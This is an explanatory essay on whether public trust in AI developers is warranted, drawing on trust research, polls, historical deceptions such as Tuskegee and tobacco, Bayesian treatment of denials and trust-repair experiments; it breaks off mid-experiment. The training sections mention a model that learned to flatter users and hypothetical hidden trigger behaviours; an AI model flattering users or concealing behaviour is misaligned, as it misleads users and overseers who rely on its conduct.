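# Regaining public trust after institutional deception: lessons for AI developers

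## What it means for trust in an AI developer to be warranted

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. People type private questions into these companies' products and act on the answers. The companies publish accounts of where their training data came from, what they do with users' conversations and how they want their models to behave, but most people have no way to check them. Other institutions have asked for trust on similar terms, and some were lying. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service let Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, believe it was treating them while it withheld treatment. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only while a test ran. Apologies, disclosure laws, consent rules, audits and oversight bodies followed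 scandals like these, with mixed results. Whether such measures could work for AI developers depends on their goal, and simply increasing trust is a poor one.

### Trust, and what deserves it

Many researchers take their definition of trust from Denise Rousseau, Sim Sitkin, Ronald Burt and Colin Camerer, who in 1998 compared how several disciplines used the word. They described trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they expect good intentions or good behaviour from somebody else. A woman who leaves her spare key with a neighbour accepts the risk that he will go through her drawers because she expects that he won't. Trust requires both the risk and the expectation. If she accepted the risk without expecting him to behave well, she would merely be resigned to it, which is roughly the position of an employee whose boss insists on a particular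 chatbot.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the trusted party. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) bases it on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant task. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond what profit would dictate. Integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts, such as keeping one's word. An AI developer needs the skill to keep conversations secure and to make a model behave as intended. It also needs enough goodwill to drop a feature that makes money by keeping lonely people talking, and enough integrity to tell the truth about what it did. People react differently to a lapse of skill, which research on trust repair calls a competence violation, than to a lapse of honesty, which it calls an integrity violation.

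Mayer and his co-authors wrote about how trustworthy somebody seems. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of work from two AI ethics conferences, points out that scholars use "trustworthiness" for both that impression and the real quality. Where deception is the worry, the word has to mean the real quality, because a successful deceiver seems more trustworthy than he is.

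The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people who set out to "rebuild trust" have the wrong aim. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him, and he defrauded them. O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it and not those who don't, which requires judging each matter separately. One of her examples is a schoolteacher she would trust to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone might sensibly trust an AI developer to write good software but doubt its account of where it got the books it trained its models on.

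*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers something close to a test of whether trust in an AI model is warranted, and its reasoning also applies to the company behind the model. In this account, trust always concerns a "contract", a particular thing the model should do, such as predict accurately or treat two groups alike. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. One way to check is to ask whether the trust would change if the capability did. The paper also proposes an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

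Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program with a handsome interface. A user who believes its predictions because the screen looks professional has high but unwarranted trust, because he would still believe them if an engineer crippled the model, and he will misuse the tool. Another user might refuse to use an excellent model because its interface is ugly. Her distrust is also unwarranted, because no improvement to the model would change her mind, and she will miss out on a useful tool. Unwarranted trust does occur in practice. Jacovi and colleagues cite research in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

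An honest party can therefore receive unwarranted trust. Suppose a developer promises not to train on the conversations of users who opt out, and keeps the promise. If it quietly broke the promise next month, nearly all of those users would go on believing it. So their trust is unwarranted today, even though nobody is deceiving them. For trust to be warranted, the developer must behave well, and there must also be some way that bad conduct would come to the attention of the people who trust it.

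### How a developer trains a model

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer collects and filters an enormous amount of material (web pages, books, articles, computer code, often images and sound) and has the model repeatedly predict the next small piece of text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument, along with many of the errors and prejudices in the material. After pretraining, it can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant.

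In the second stage, the developer trains the model's behaviour. Staff and contractors write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains another model to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then learns to give answers that this second model scores highly. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the score. The developer also writes down how the model should behave, in a document called a behaviour specification when published, and has an AI model grade answers against it. Users' conversations can be used for training too.

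A model's conduct comes from decisions about which data to collect, which to discard and which behavior to reward, rather than being written line by line, and the result can surprise the people who made those decisions. If the people who compare its answers during training prefer agreement, the model learns to flatter, whether or not anyone intended that.

### What outsiders take on the developer's word

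Anybody with an account can see how a finished model answers. The developer's data practices and its training choices are mostly out of sight, and for both the public has little beyond the company's statements. On data, an outsider cannot settle questions like these:

- Which books, websites and private archives went into the training data, and did the developer have permission to copy them?
- Do the conversations of users who opted out, or who deleted their history, really stay out of training?
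- Which employees and contractors can read users' conversations, and how long does the company keep them?

Questioning the model gives only limited evidence of what it was trained on. If it recites a long passage from a novel, the novel, or something that quotes it at length, was very probably in the training data. But a failure to recite the passage doesn't show that the novel was absent, because a model reproduces only a small part of its training text word for word.

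On training choices the open questions are of a different sort:

- What did the developer reward in practice, and does that match the rules it published?
- Did it train the model to serve the company, for instance by prolonging conversations or going easy on the company's own products?
- Did anyone build in a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, where testers are unlikely to look?
- Which bad test results did the developer leave out of the system card, the report it publishes with a model on tests, risks and safeguards?

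Outsiders can often see how an AI model behaves without knowing why. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. Users noticed the flattery themselves, but the explanation came from OpenAI, which said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training against flattery. That explanation is plausible and describes a mistake, but the conversations might have looked much the same if the company had wanted a more ingratiating product.

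Test results do not remove the need to judge whether people are trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues observe that trust based on a model's performance in tests is really trust in the testing. When lay people rely on an expert's verdict, their trust is warranted only if the expert deserves it. As long as a developer designs the tests, runs them and chooses which results to publish, anyone who trusts the results is trusting the developer.

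### Where public trust in AI companies stands

Pollsters have asked about AI products, AI in general, businesses that use AI and the companies that build it, and news reports tend to combine the answers. Wording also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out polls of volunteers who sign up online. The two methods can give very different results. In one sign-up poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random panel.

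Five surveys cover trust in companies. Pew Research Center (2026) comes closest to asking a random sample about AI developers, though its question also covers firms that only use AI. Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup asked about businesses in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the results, and Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the question wording. Anthropic (2026) commissioned its own very large survey. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents figures from the polling company Morning Consult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly digest of data on AI, includes an international survey by the pollster Ipsos.

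| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 US adults, May 2026 | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some |
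| Anthropic | 51,993 people in the US aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use (Anthropic's paraphrase) | 15% trust them |
| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | Trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly | "Cannot trust" leads "can trust" by 14 points |
| Stanford HAI | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March–April 2025 | "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data" | 48% agree |

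Pew's 8% and Gallup's 27% differ mostly because Gallup's figure includes people who trust businesses "some". Including Pew's "some" responses raises its figure to 33%. Neither series shows a collapse. Pew's numbers have barely moved since August 2024. Gallup's rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (*Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, 2025). They slipped this year, with a larger drop among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%.

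AI companies scored 15% in Anthropic's survey, the lowest of any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is one of those companies, but it had little reason to invent a result so unfavorable to itself. The 52,000 respondents came from an opt-in online panel, a weakness that the size of the sample does not fix.

Morning Consult also asked people which statements about American AI companies they agreed with, and the answers fit Mayer's three grounds quite neatly. On ability, 24% called the companies innovative and their technology impressive. On goodwill, 13% thought they sincerely wanted to limit the harm their products do. On integrity, 13% thought they were upfront about limitations and risks, 12% called their leaders generally credible and trustworthy, and 32% agreed that they train AI on people's data without clear consent.

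Trust in the products is separate from trust in the companies, and it is also low. In the same Morning Consult survey, 63% trusted AI only a little or not at all. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% did not trust it much or at all, while 63% had used it. Heavy use is weak evidence of trust in the makers. Pew found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and that 42% of those users get medical advice from them, but only 8% of Americans have real confidence in the companies. Among people who don't use chatbots, 45% cited distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, which is a doubt about the product, and 54% cited concern about what would happen to their personal information, which is largely a doubt about the company.

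Americans also trust ChatGPT much less than people in some other countries do. Morning Consult's net trust score, the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it, was 18 in the United States, 72.5 in India and 80.4 in Nigeria.

None of these figures can show whether the trust or distrust is warranted, because polls measure attitudes, not the companies' conduct. Much of both may have little to do with conduct. In Morning Consult's data, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and 80% had none of xAI, so many of those who judge "AI companies" are judging firms they know nothing about. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The two parties may care about different things the company did, but party loyalty seems the more likely cause. In Just Capital's *People Worry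 AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), an online poll of 1,000 volunteers, 55% said that pausing AI development for more careful testing would raise their trust in AI models, and 51% said it would raise their trust in the companies. Of those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% said they would still distrust AI, and 23% said they already trusted it.

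## When suspicion of an institution is reasonable

Past deception probably explains some of the distrust in those polls. Documents have since confirmed three claims that would have made a person sound like a crank in 1965: that government doctors were leaving men with syphilis untreated to see what happened to them, that the CIA had slipped LSD to strangers, and that cigarette makers privately accepted that smoking caused cancer.

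### Three deceptions on the record

The Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study to learn what syphilis does to Black men who get no treatment. Its doctors enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without it in Macon County, Alabama, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the CDC, the federal disease-control agency that later ran the study. *Racism and Research*, by the historian Allan Brandt (1978), reconstructs the deception from the doctors' letters. The men came forward only when the service offered care, so the doctors told them they had "bad blood", a local name for syphilis and several other complaints, and promised to treat it. Most of the men got a mercury ointment that did not work. Some younger ones apparently got a real drug in doses too small to help. The doctors also wanted a spinal tap from each man to see whether the disease had reached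 the nervous system. They told the men it was a "special treatment", though the procedure is painful and cures nothing.

The US Public Health Service planned its Tuskegee syphilis study to last six months, but it ran for forty years. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, but the doctors did not offer it to the men in the study, and several times they tried to stop them from getting any treatment. In 1969 the CDC's director convened a panel to review the study, and the panel recommended continuing. One panel member worked for the Milbank Memorial Fund, the charity that paid for the men's burials, according to the fund's own timeline (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2022). The study ended only after the Associated Press reported on it in July 1972. At that point 74 of the men were still alive, and at least 28, perhaps more than 100, had died of advanced syphilis. The government settled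 a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974 and apologised in 1997.

The service deceived the men and their families, but it never hid the study from other doctors. It published a first report in 1936, with the word "untreated" in the title, and another every four to six years through the 1960s.

The second case is harder to describe, because the CIA destroyed most of the evidence. MKUltra was a cover name for research on drugs and the control of behaviour, which ran from 1953 to 1964 according to the CIA's (1977) account to Congress. One aim was to find a drug that would make prisoners tell the truth. Some of the subjects were volunteers, but others did not know they were being tested. Sex workers were paid to bring men to apartments in New York and San Francisco, where CIA agents watched the effects of the LSD in their drinks. In November 1953 CIA officers spiked the drink of Frank Olson, an army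 scientist, who fell to his death from a hotel window nine days later. His family did not learn about the drug for more than twenty years. Some academics did not know that the CIA was funding their work, because the money came through front organisations. In April 1953, days before approving the project, the agency's director, Allen Dulles, complained in a speech that the West had "no human guinea pigs" on whom to test Soviet methods of mind control.

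In 1973 CIA director Richard Helms ordered the MKUltra files destroyed. Two official inquiries, one of them the Senate's Church Committee, made the programme public in 1975. In 1977 the CIA found seven boxes of surviving files, mostly financial papers that staff had stored elsewhere. Its director used them to list 149 subprojects at 80 institutions, including six subprojects that tested drugs on people without their knowledge. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing record, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), remains one of the main public sources, but nobody knows how much is missing from it.

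The tobacco companies deceived far more people through newspaper advertisements. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the big American firms met in New York and hired a public relations agency. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They acknowledged the reports about lung cancer but told readers that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also promised to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and to pay for independent research through a new committee.

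People inside the companies were already reaching other conclusions. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and found that they tended to confirm the link with cancer. British industry scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive, and in 1969 an executive there wrote, "Doubt is our product." The companies kept up their public denials, and in April 1994 seven chief executives swore to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Papers leaked that year, and millions of pages that the companies later released because of lawsuits, settled the dispute. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to defraud the public for half a century.

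### What the news from Tuskegee may have cost

Warranted distrust can also hurt the people who feel it. The best-known attempt to measure this harm is *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018), which examines what happened to Black men in general after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study.

Alsan and Wanamaker combined three comparisons to separate the effect of the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study from everything else that changed in the 1970s. They measured the change in older Black men's health after the disclosure, then compared it with the change among other groups over the same years, such as white men and Black women, to remove whatever affected everybody. Finally, they checked whether the difference was larger for people living closer to the victims, reasoning that a man near Macon County, Alabama, would take the news more personally than a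 man in Seattle. This last comparison helps rule out causes such as a nationwide rise in heart disease among Black men, which would not fade with distance from Macon County.

"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" found that after the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, older Black men mistrusted doctors more, saw them less, both in and out of hospital, and died sooner. Its estimates imply that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, which would account for about 35% of the 1980 gap between Black and white men and about 25% of the gap between Black men and Black women. If the estimate is right, probably many more men died because they avoided doctors after the disclosure than because the study withheld penicillin.

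This finding may be wrong. The method can't separate the effect of Tuskegee from anything else that harmed older Black men more near Macon County than elsewhere in the same years, and the Deep South was changing quickly. The economist Robert Kaestner re-examined the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024) and concluded that the theory lacked support, the methods were faulty and the article gave no credible evidence of a rise in Black men's deaths.

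Surveys also give reason to doubt that knowledge of the Tuskegee syphilis study explains Black Americans' mistrust of medicine. For *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care*, Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005) telephoned 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore. Black respondents mistrusted medical care more, but they knew no more about the study than white respondents did, and people who knew about it were no more mistrustful than people who didn't. The paper attributes the racial gap in mistrust to broader history and personal experience. *The legacy of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, a larger survey of 826 adults in three cities, found that Black respondents were more likely to have heard of the study, but awareness of it was not associated with willingness to take part in medical research. White (2005), in *Misinformation and misbeliefs in the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*,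 replied to the Baltimore survey that false beliefs about the study feed mistrust, and that a test of correct knowledge could miss them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alsan and Wanamaker studied older men in the years just after the news broke, while the surveys questioned adults of all ages three decades later. A man can also learn to avoid hospitals from his father without ever hearing of Tuskegee. Still, the surveys count against the popular idea that this one scandal explains Black Americans' mistrust of medicine today. After Kaestner's critique, the estimate of 1.5 years also looks too uncertain to treat as established.

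### Why a denial changes so little

When an institution faces an accusation, its first response is often a denial. How much should that reassure anyone? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of guilt after the denial = odds before × (chance that a guilty institution would deny ÷ chance that an innocent one would)

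Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company is hiding a defect in its product. An innocent company would deny it, say, 99% of the time, since lawyers occasionally advise silence. A guilty company would probably deny it too, say 95% of the time. A denial therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 95/99, or about 0.96, which lowers the probability from 10% to 9.6%. Publishing the denial more prominently would not change this calculation.

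The result depends heavily on the 95% chance that a guilty institution denies wrongdoing. Before 1972 a reasonable American might have supposed that the Public Health Service, if asked about something as ugly as Tuskegee, would usually admit it, because its doctors were decent people and somebody would refuse to lie. If the chance that a guilty institution denies is only 30%, the same denial lowers the probability of wrongdoing from 10% to about 3%. A history like that of the tobacco companies therefore makes wrongdoing seem more likely at the start and makes denials nearly worthless as evidence, since people now know that guilty institutions can keep denying for forty years. Similarly, the destruction of the MKUltra files made a lack of incriminating records weaker evidence of innocence, because an institution may have shredded them.

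The starting figure of 10% cannot come from the three cases. They are famous because they were extreme, and nobody has counted the agencies and companies that faced similar temptations and behaved well. The cases show that a respectable institution can deceive people for decades, but not how often this happens, and people who agree about everything above can still disagree about how often it does.

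Philosophers have debated much the same question about conspiracy theories, meaning explanations of events by the secret plans of powerful people. Räikkä and Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Phobia*, observe that scholars mostly ask why people believe such theories, assuming the answer will help fight them. That skips the question of whether a given theory is true. In a 1995 critique of Karl Popper and in later work, Charles Pigden argued that nobody can sensibly reject conspiracy theories as a class. History is full of coups and cover-ups, and anyone who refused on principle to believe in plots would have to reject the standard account of Watergate.

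David Coady focuses instead on the official story. How much belief it deserves depends on how honest and independent a country's officials and journalists are, so calling an account "official" is little reason by itself to believe it. In *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), M R. X. Dentith defends particularism, the view that each theory should be judged on its own evidence. Dentith adds that conspiracies are more common than most people suppose, so many of us start with too low a probability. In the calculation above, Pigden's and Dentith's arguments concern the 10%, and Coady's concern how much weight the denial deserves.

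### Where suspicion overreaches

None of this justifies believing the worst about an institution. Many people think that the government doctors in the Tuskegee study infected the men with syphilis, but the doctors chose men who already had it. A historian who has spent decades correcting journalists and public figures on the details recalls in Nursing Clio (2024) that two members of Congress from opposite parties made that mistake at a single hearing. *Clearing the myths of time* (2005) reported a survey in which more than a quarter of the Black Americans questioned believed that AIDS came from a laboratory, and 16% believed that the US government had created it to control the Black population. Laura Bogart, who led the survey, traced such beliefs to past and present discrimination in health care, including Tuskegee. That history makes the beliefs understandable, but it does not show that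 the government created AIDS, and there is good evidence that HIV crossed to humans from apes and monkeys in Africa.

Another mistake is to treat a denial as a sign of guilt. An innocent company is at least as likely to deny an accusation as a guilty one, so a denial cannot make guilt more likely. Someone who would grow more suspicious whether the company denied the accusation or said nothing is no longer using the evidence.

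Brian Keeley's 1999 article *Of Conspiracy Theories* explains how a suspicion can become less reasonable over time. Keeley agrees with Pigden that no general feature rules conspiracy theories out, but he worries about theories that have been around for years without turning up good evidence. To explain the failure, a believer has to add to the plot the police who found nothing, then the reporters who checked, then the scientists who disagreed. Eventually he must distrust nearly every source from which anyone learns anything, including the ones he relies on for his own theory. Keeley doesn't say exactly how much distrust is too much. Particularists reply that the amount a theory requires depends on how many people the plot needs, which one can find out only by looking into the particular case.

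### How long a secret lasts

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on that price. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is

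L = 1 − exp(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. Grimes used it as the yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential turns that rate into the chance of exposure within *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p*, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, from three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM (at most 30,000 people over six years), the Tuskegee syphilis study (6,700 people over 25 years, counting from when penicillin should have ended it) and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people over six years). He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to *p*. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave about 4 in a million, and the FBI case about 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure, 4.09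 in a million, and deliberately high head counts, because both choices make secrets look easier to keep.

If 1,000 people share a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a given year is about 0.41%. Over ten years the chance is 4%, so the secret would very probably hold. Exposure is much more likely when far more people know. Grimes calculated that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A vaccine plot by the 22,000 staff of the CDC and the World Health Organization would take about 35 years to reach a 95% chance. To keep the risk under 5% for 25 years, no more than 502 people could know.

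Weeks later Grimes published a *Correction* (2016), because the original formula was wrong when the number of people in on the secret changed over time. The figures above assume a constant number, so they still stand. He later applied the corrected model to theories about COVID-19 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The formula still gives odd results for large plots. Because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, even the largest plot has about three years before exposure is 95% likely. A hidden cancer cure with 714,000 people in on it therefore reaches that point after 3.2 years, only slightly sooner than a faked moon landing.

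A more serious objection is that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out, since nobody can include the ones that didn't. Suppose that for every exposed secret there were nine others, equally old and equally widely shared, that nobody has discovered. The chance of exposure over the period would then be 10% instead of 50%, and *p* would be about seven times lower. Grimes concedes that this selection may bias his estimate upwards, but thinks his other cautious choices outweigh it. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen disagrees. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, he builds on Coady's doubts, calls the study seriously flawed in several ways, and points out that it is difficult to know how many conspiracies succeed.

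Tuskegee is also a poor source for *p*. The doctors published the study in journals, so it was hardly the kind of secret that the model describes. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, Bill Jenkins, a government statistician, raised ethical concerns about the study in the 1960s in a newsletter he had helped to start, but the study continued. A leak leads to exposure only if somebody with influence listens, and the formula doesn't account for that.

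Still, the model supports Keeley's point for plots involving very large numbers of people. Even with *p* seven times lower, a plot among hundreds of thousands of people would probably collapse within a few decades. The model is much less informative about a secret shared by two hundred people.

### Secret training on excluded chats

One complaint in the Morning Consult survey was that AI companies train on people's data without clear consent. Much of this training is disclosed, since several developers train on ordinary users' chats by default and say so in their terms. A more serious suspicion is that a developer promises to exclude the chats of users who opt out but trains on them anyway.

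Keeley's test does not count against this theory, because few people would have to know about the exclusion, probably fewer than two hundred. It happens in the software that assembles the training data, so the engineers who maintain that software would know, along with some researchers who work with the data and a few managers and lawyers. Regulators, journalists and rival scientists would not need to take part, since they cannot see the data.

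With 200 people and five years, Grimes's lowest *p* gives a 0.4% chance that the secret would have come out, and the FBI figure, the highest, gives 21%. The chance for AI developers may be towards the upper end, because their staff often move to competitors and talk to reporters, but that is a guess. If suspicion again starts at an illustrative 10%, the developer's denial lowers it to 9.6%. Five years without a leak then leave it at 9.6% on the lower estimate and reduce it to 7.7% on the higher one. Together, the two tests give users almost no reason to change their minds, whether they began by suspecting the company or trusting it.

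The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the starting estimate of how likely the company is to use excluded chats secretly, and there are arguments on both sides. The temptation is probably weak. If most users never change the default setting, the excluded chats would add little to the large amount of data the company already has, and using them would risk lawsuits and a scandal. On the other hand, the chats of people who opt out may be unusually valuable, for instance because they contain professional work. Deliberate cheating of this kind looks unlikely for a large developer, but it is plausible enough that the suspicion isn't paranoid.

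An accident seems the more plausible way for excluded chats to end up in training. A filter could fail, or an engineer could copy an old dataset without the users' latest choices. Grimes's model doesn't help in this case, since people cannot leak what they don't know, and the company would sincerely believe its false denial. More useful evidence would be something a developer could not easily produce if the chats were in the data. Suppose an outsider searched the training data, with an 80% chance of finding excluded chats if they were there and a 5% chance of a false alarm if they weren't. A clean result would lower the 10% estimate to about 2%, and it would be evidence against an accident as well as a lie.

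## What experiments show about repairing trust after a deception

An outside search of the training data would give users a reason to change their minds about a developer. Institutions that deceived people usually start with something easier, such as a denial, an apology, a promise or an announcement of reforms. Since about 2000, psychologists and management researchers have tested these responses in experiments, mostly on students. The researchers build a little trust, break it, and measure how much of it returns.

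### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

People judge honesty and skill differently. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* with a theory from the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer. Most of us assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly, for lack of effort or luck, while an unskilled person cannot perform well. We therefore take one excellent performance as proof of skill and give little weight to a poor one. We also assume that an honest person never cheats, while a dishonest person cheats or behaves well as it suits them. So we take one theft as proof of dishonesty, and years without another do little to change our minds, because dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time.

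This habit seems reasonable under Bayes' rule. If an honest manager lies on 1% of the occasions when lying would benefit them, and a dishonest one on 20%, a lie multiplies the odds that a manager is dishonest by 20. Each honest act on such an occasion multiplies the odds by 80/99, or about 0.81, so it takes about fourteen honest acts to cancel the lie. If a competent accountant botches 20% of difficult tax returns and an incompetent one botches 50%, a botched return multiplies the odds of incompetence by 2.5, and two good returns cancel it. The percentages are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever honest people rarely lie and dishonest people often tell the truth.

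### Apology against denial

Kim and colleagues tested whether an accused person should apologise or deny the accusation. They showed 200 students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior tax job. The recruiter told her that people at her last firm said she had filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also read a state accountancy board ruling that found her either guilty or innocent.

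The students rated the applicant from 1 to 7. These are the averages when they had no ruling or a guilty one:

| Accusation | Ruling | Integrity, after apology | Integrity, after denial | Would hire, after apology | Would hire, after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | None | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Did not know the rules | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Did it on purpose | None | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
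| Did it on purpose | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

In experiments, an apology repaired trust better than a denial after an accusation of ignorance, but a denial worked much better after an accusation of dishonesty, as long as nobody knew the truth. An apology promises better conduct but also confirms guilt, and when the accusation is dishonesty, confirming it does more damage than the promise can repair. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues found in 2007 that declining to comment is also a poor response to an accusation of dishonesty.

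When the applicant denied an honest mistake and the board then found her guilty, her integrity score was 2.62, almost the same as when she admitted deliberate fraud. Her lie had turned a competence violation into an integrity violation.

Kim and colleagues found that an applicant guilty of fraud who had lied about it did about as well on most measures as one who had confessed, but students were much less willing to hire the liar. Without a ruling on her guilt, the guilty applicant's hiring score was 0.88 points higher if she denied the fraud than if she apologized (4.45 against 3.57). If the truth came out, it was 1.25 points lower (2.82 against 4.07). Lying therefore gives her a higher expected hiring score unless the chance of exposure is above roughly 41%, or 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 1.25). The exact figure means little because it mixes scores from two groups of students. But Grimes's formula gave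 a much lower chance, at most 21%, that a secret shared by 200 people would leak within five years.

Neither a denial nor an apology fully restored trust in a job applicant accused of fraud. In a pilot with 71 students who were not in the main experiment, her integrity score fell from 5.11 to 2.14 when the recruiter made the accusation. In the main experiment, her score was 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology.

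*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) examines how people judge a company accused of wrongdoing. In the study, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read invented newspaper articles alleging that executives at a fictitious energy company, Renergi, had bribed foreign officials. The evidence was thin in one version, while in the other a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official taking a bribe from a Renergi executive. In a follow-up article, the company responded two days later by either apologising or dismissing the accusations as groundless.

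Fuoli and colleagues expected denial to fail when the evidence against the company, Renergi, was strong, in the form of a film, but it did not. With the film, Renergi scored 3.16 out of 7 for integrity after a denial and 2.43 after an apology. With weak evidence, the scores were 3.59 and 2.44. Denial also did slightly better on goodwill in both cases. On the company's perceived ability and the students' willingness to rely on it, denial did better only with weak evidence. With the film, the two responses scored about the same.

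This result may not generalise far. The students rated the strong evidence at 4.84 out of 7, so many were still in some doubt. Most were Swedes, who tend to trust one another and their courts, and they answered within minutes of reading the articles. Other research on how companies handle crises has generally favoured apologies, but Fuoli and colleagues point out that most of it concerned accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people probably blame on a lack of care or skill.

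The students had reason to prefer the denial, since a company that apologises for bribery is certainly guilty, while one that denies it may be innocent. But a guilty company can deny just as firmly, so the trust that the denial wins back is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would be no lower if the executives had paid the bribes. An honest admission can lower trust and still leave people better informed, so a developer judged only by its trust ratings has a reason to deny. The main risk of denying is exposure, and DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector* warns that people can treat a denial as a further violation.

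### What a lie leaves behind

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether good conduct could repair trust, and whether it still could after a lie. They used money to measure trust.

In their game, a player receives $6 in each round and can keep it or pass it to a partner. (Players could also keep only $3 and leave the rest to the partner, but hardly anyone did.) If the player passes the $6, it becomes $18, and the partner can return $18, $12, $9, $6 or nothing. The player gains by passing only if the partner returns more than $6, so passing the money shows trust. Players also rated their trust after every round, and the ratings matched their decisions closely.

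All 262 participants, nearly all of them aged 19 to 22, played the first role. The experimenters had invented the partner and fixed its moves in advance. It would return nothing in rounds 1 and 2, then $9, an even split, in rounds 3 to 7. Players who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw these moves.

Half of the players also received handwritten notes with false promises. Before round 1 the partner promised to return $12, and before round 2 the partner wrote, "Let's cooperate. I'll really return $12 this time." The other half got no notes before those rounds. Before round 3, some players in each half received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The experimenters could therefore compare players who had been treated identically, except that some had also been lied to.

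Fair play gradually restored trust among players who received no notes. The statistical model that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the decisions projects that about 89% of these players would pass in the long run, compared with about 52% of players who heard the lies and nothing afterwards. The two groups were equally wary in round 3, but the players who received no notes recovered much faster as the fair rounds went by, and by round 6 they were 36 percentage points ahead.

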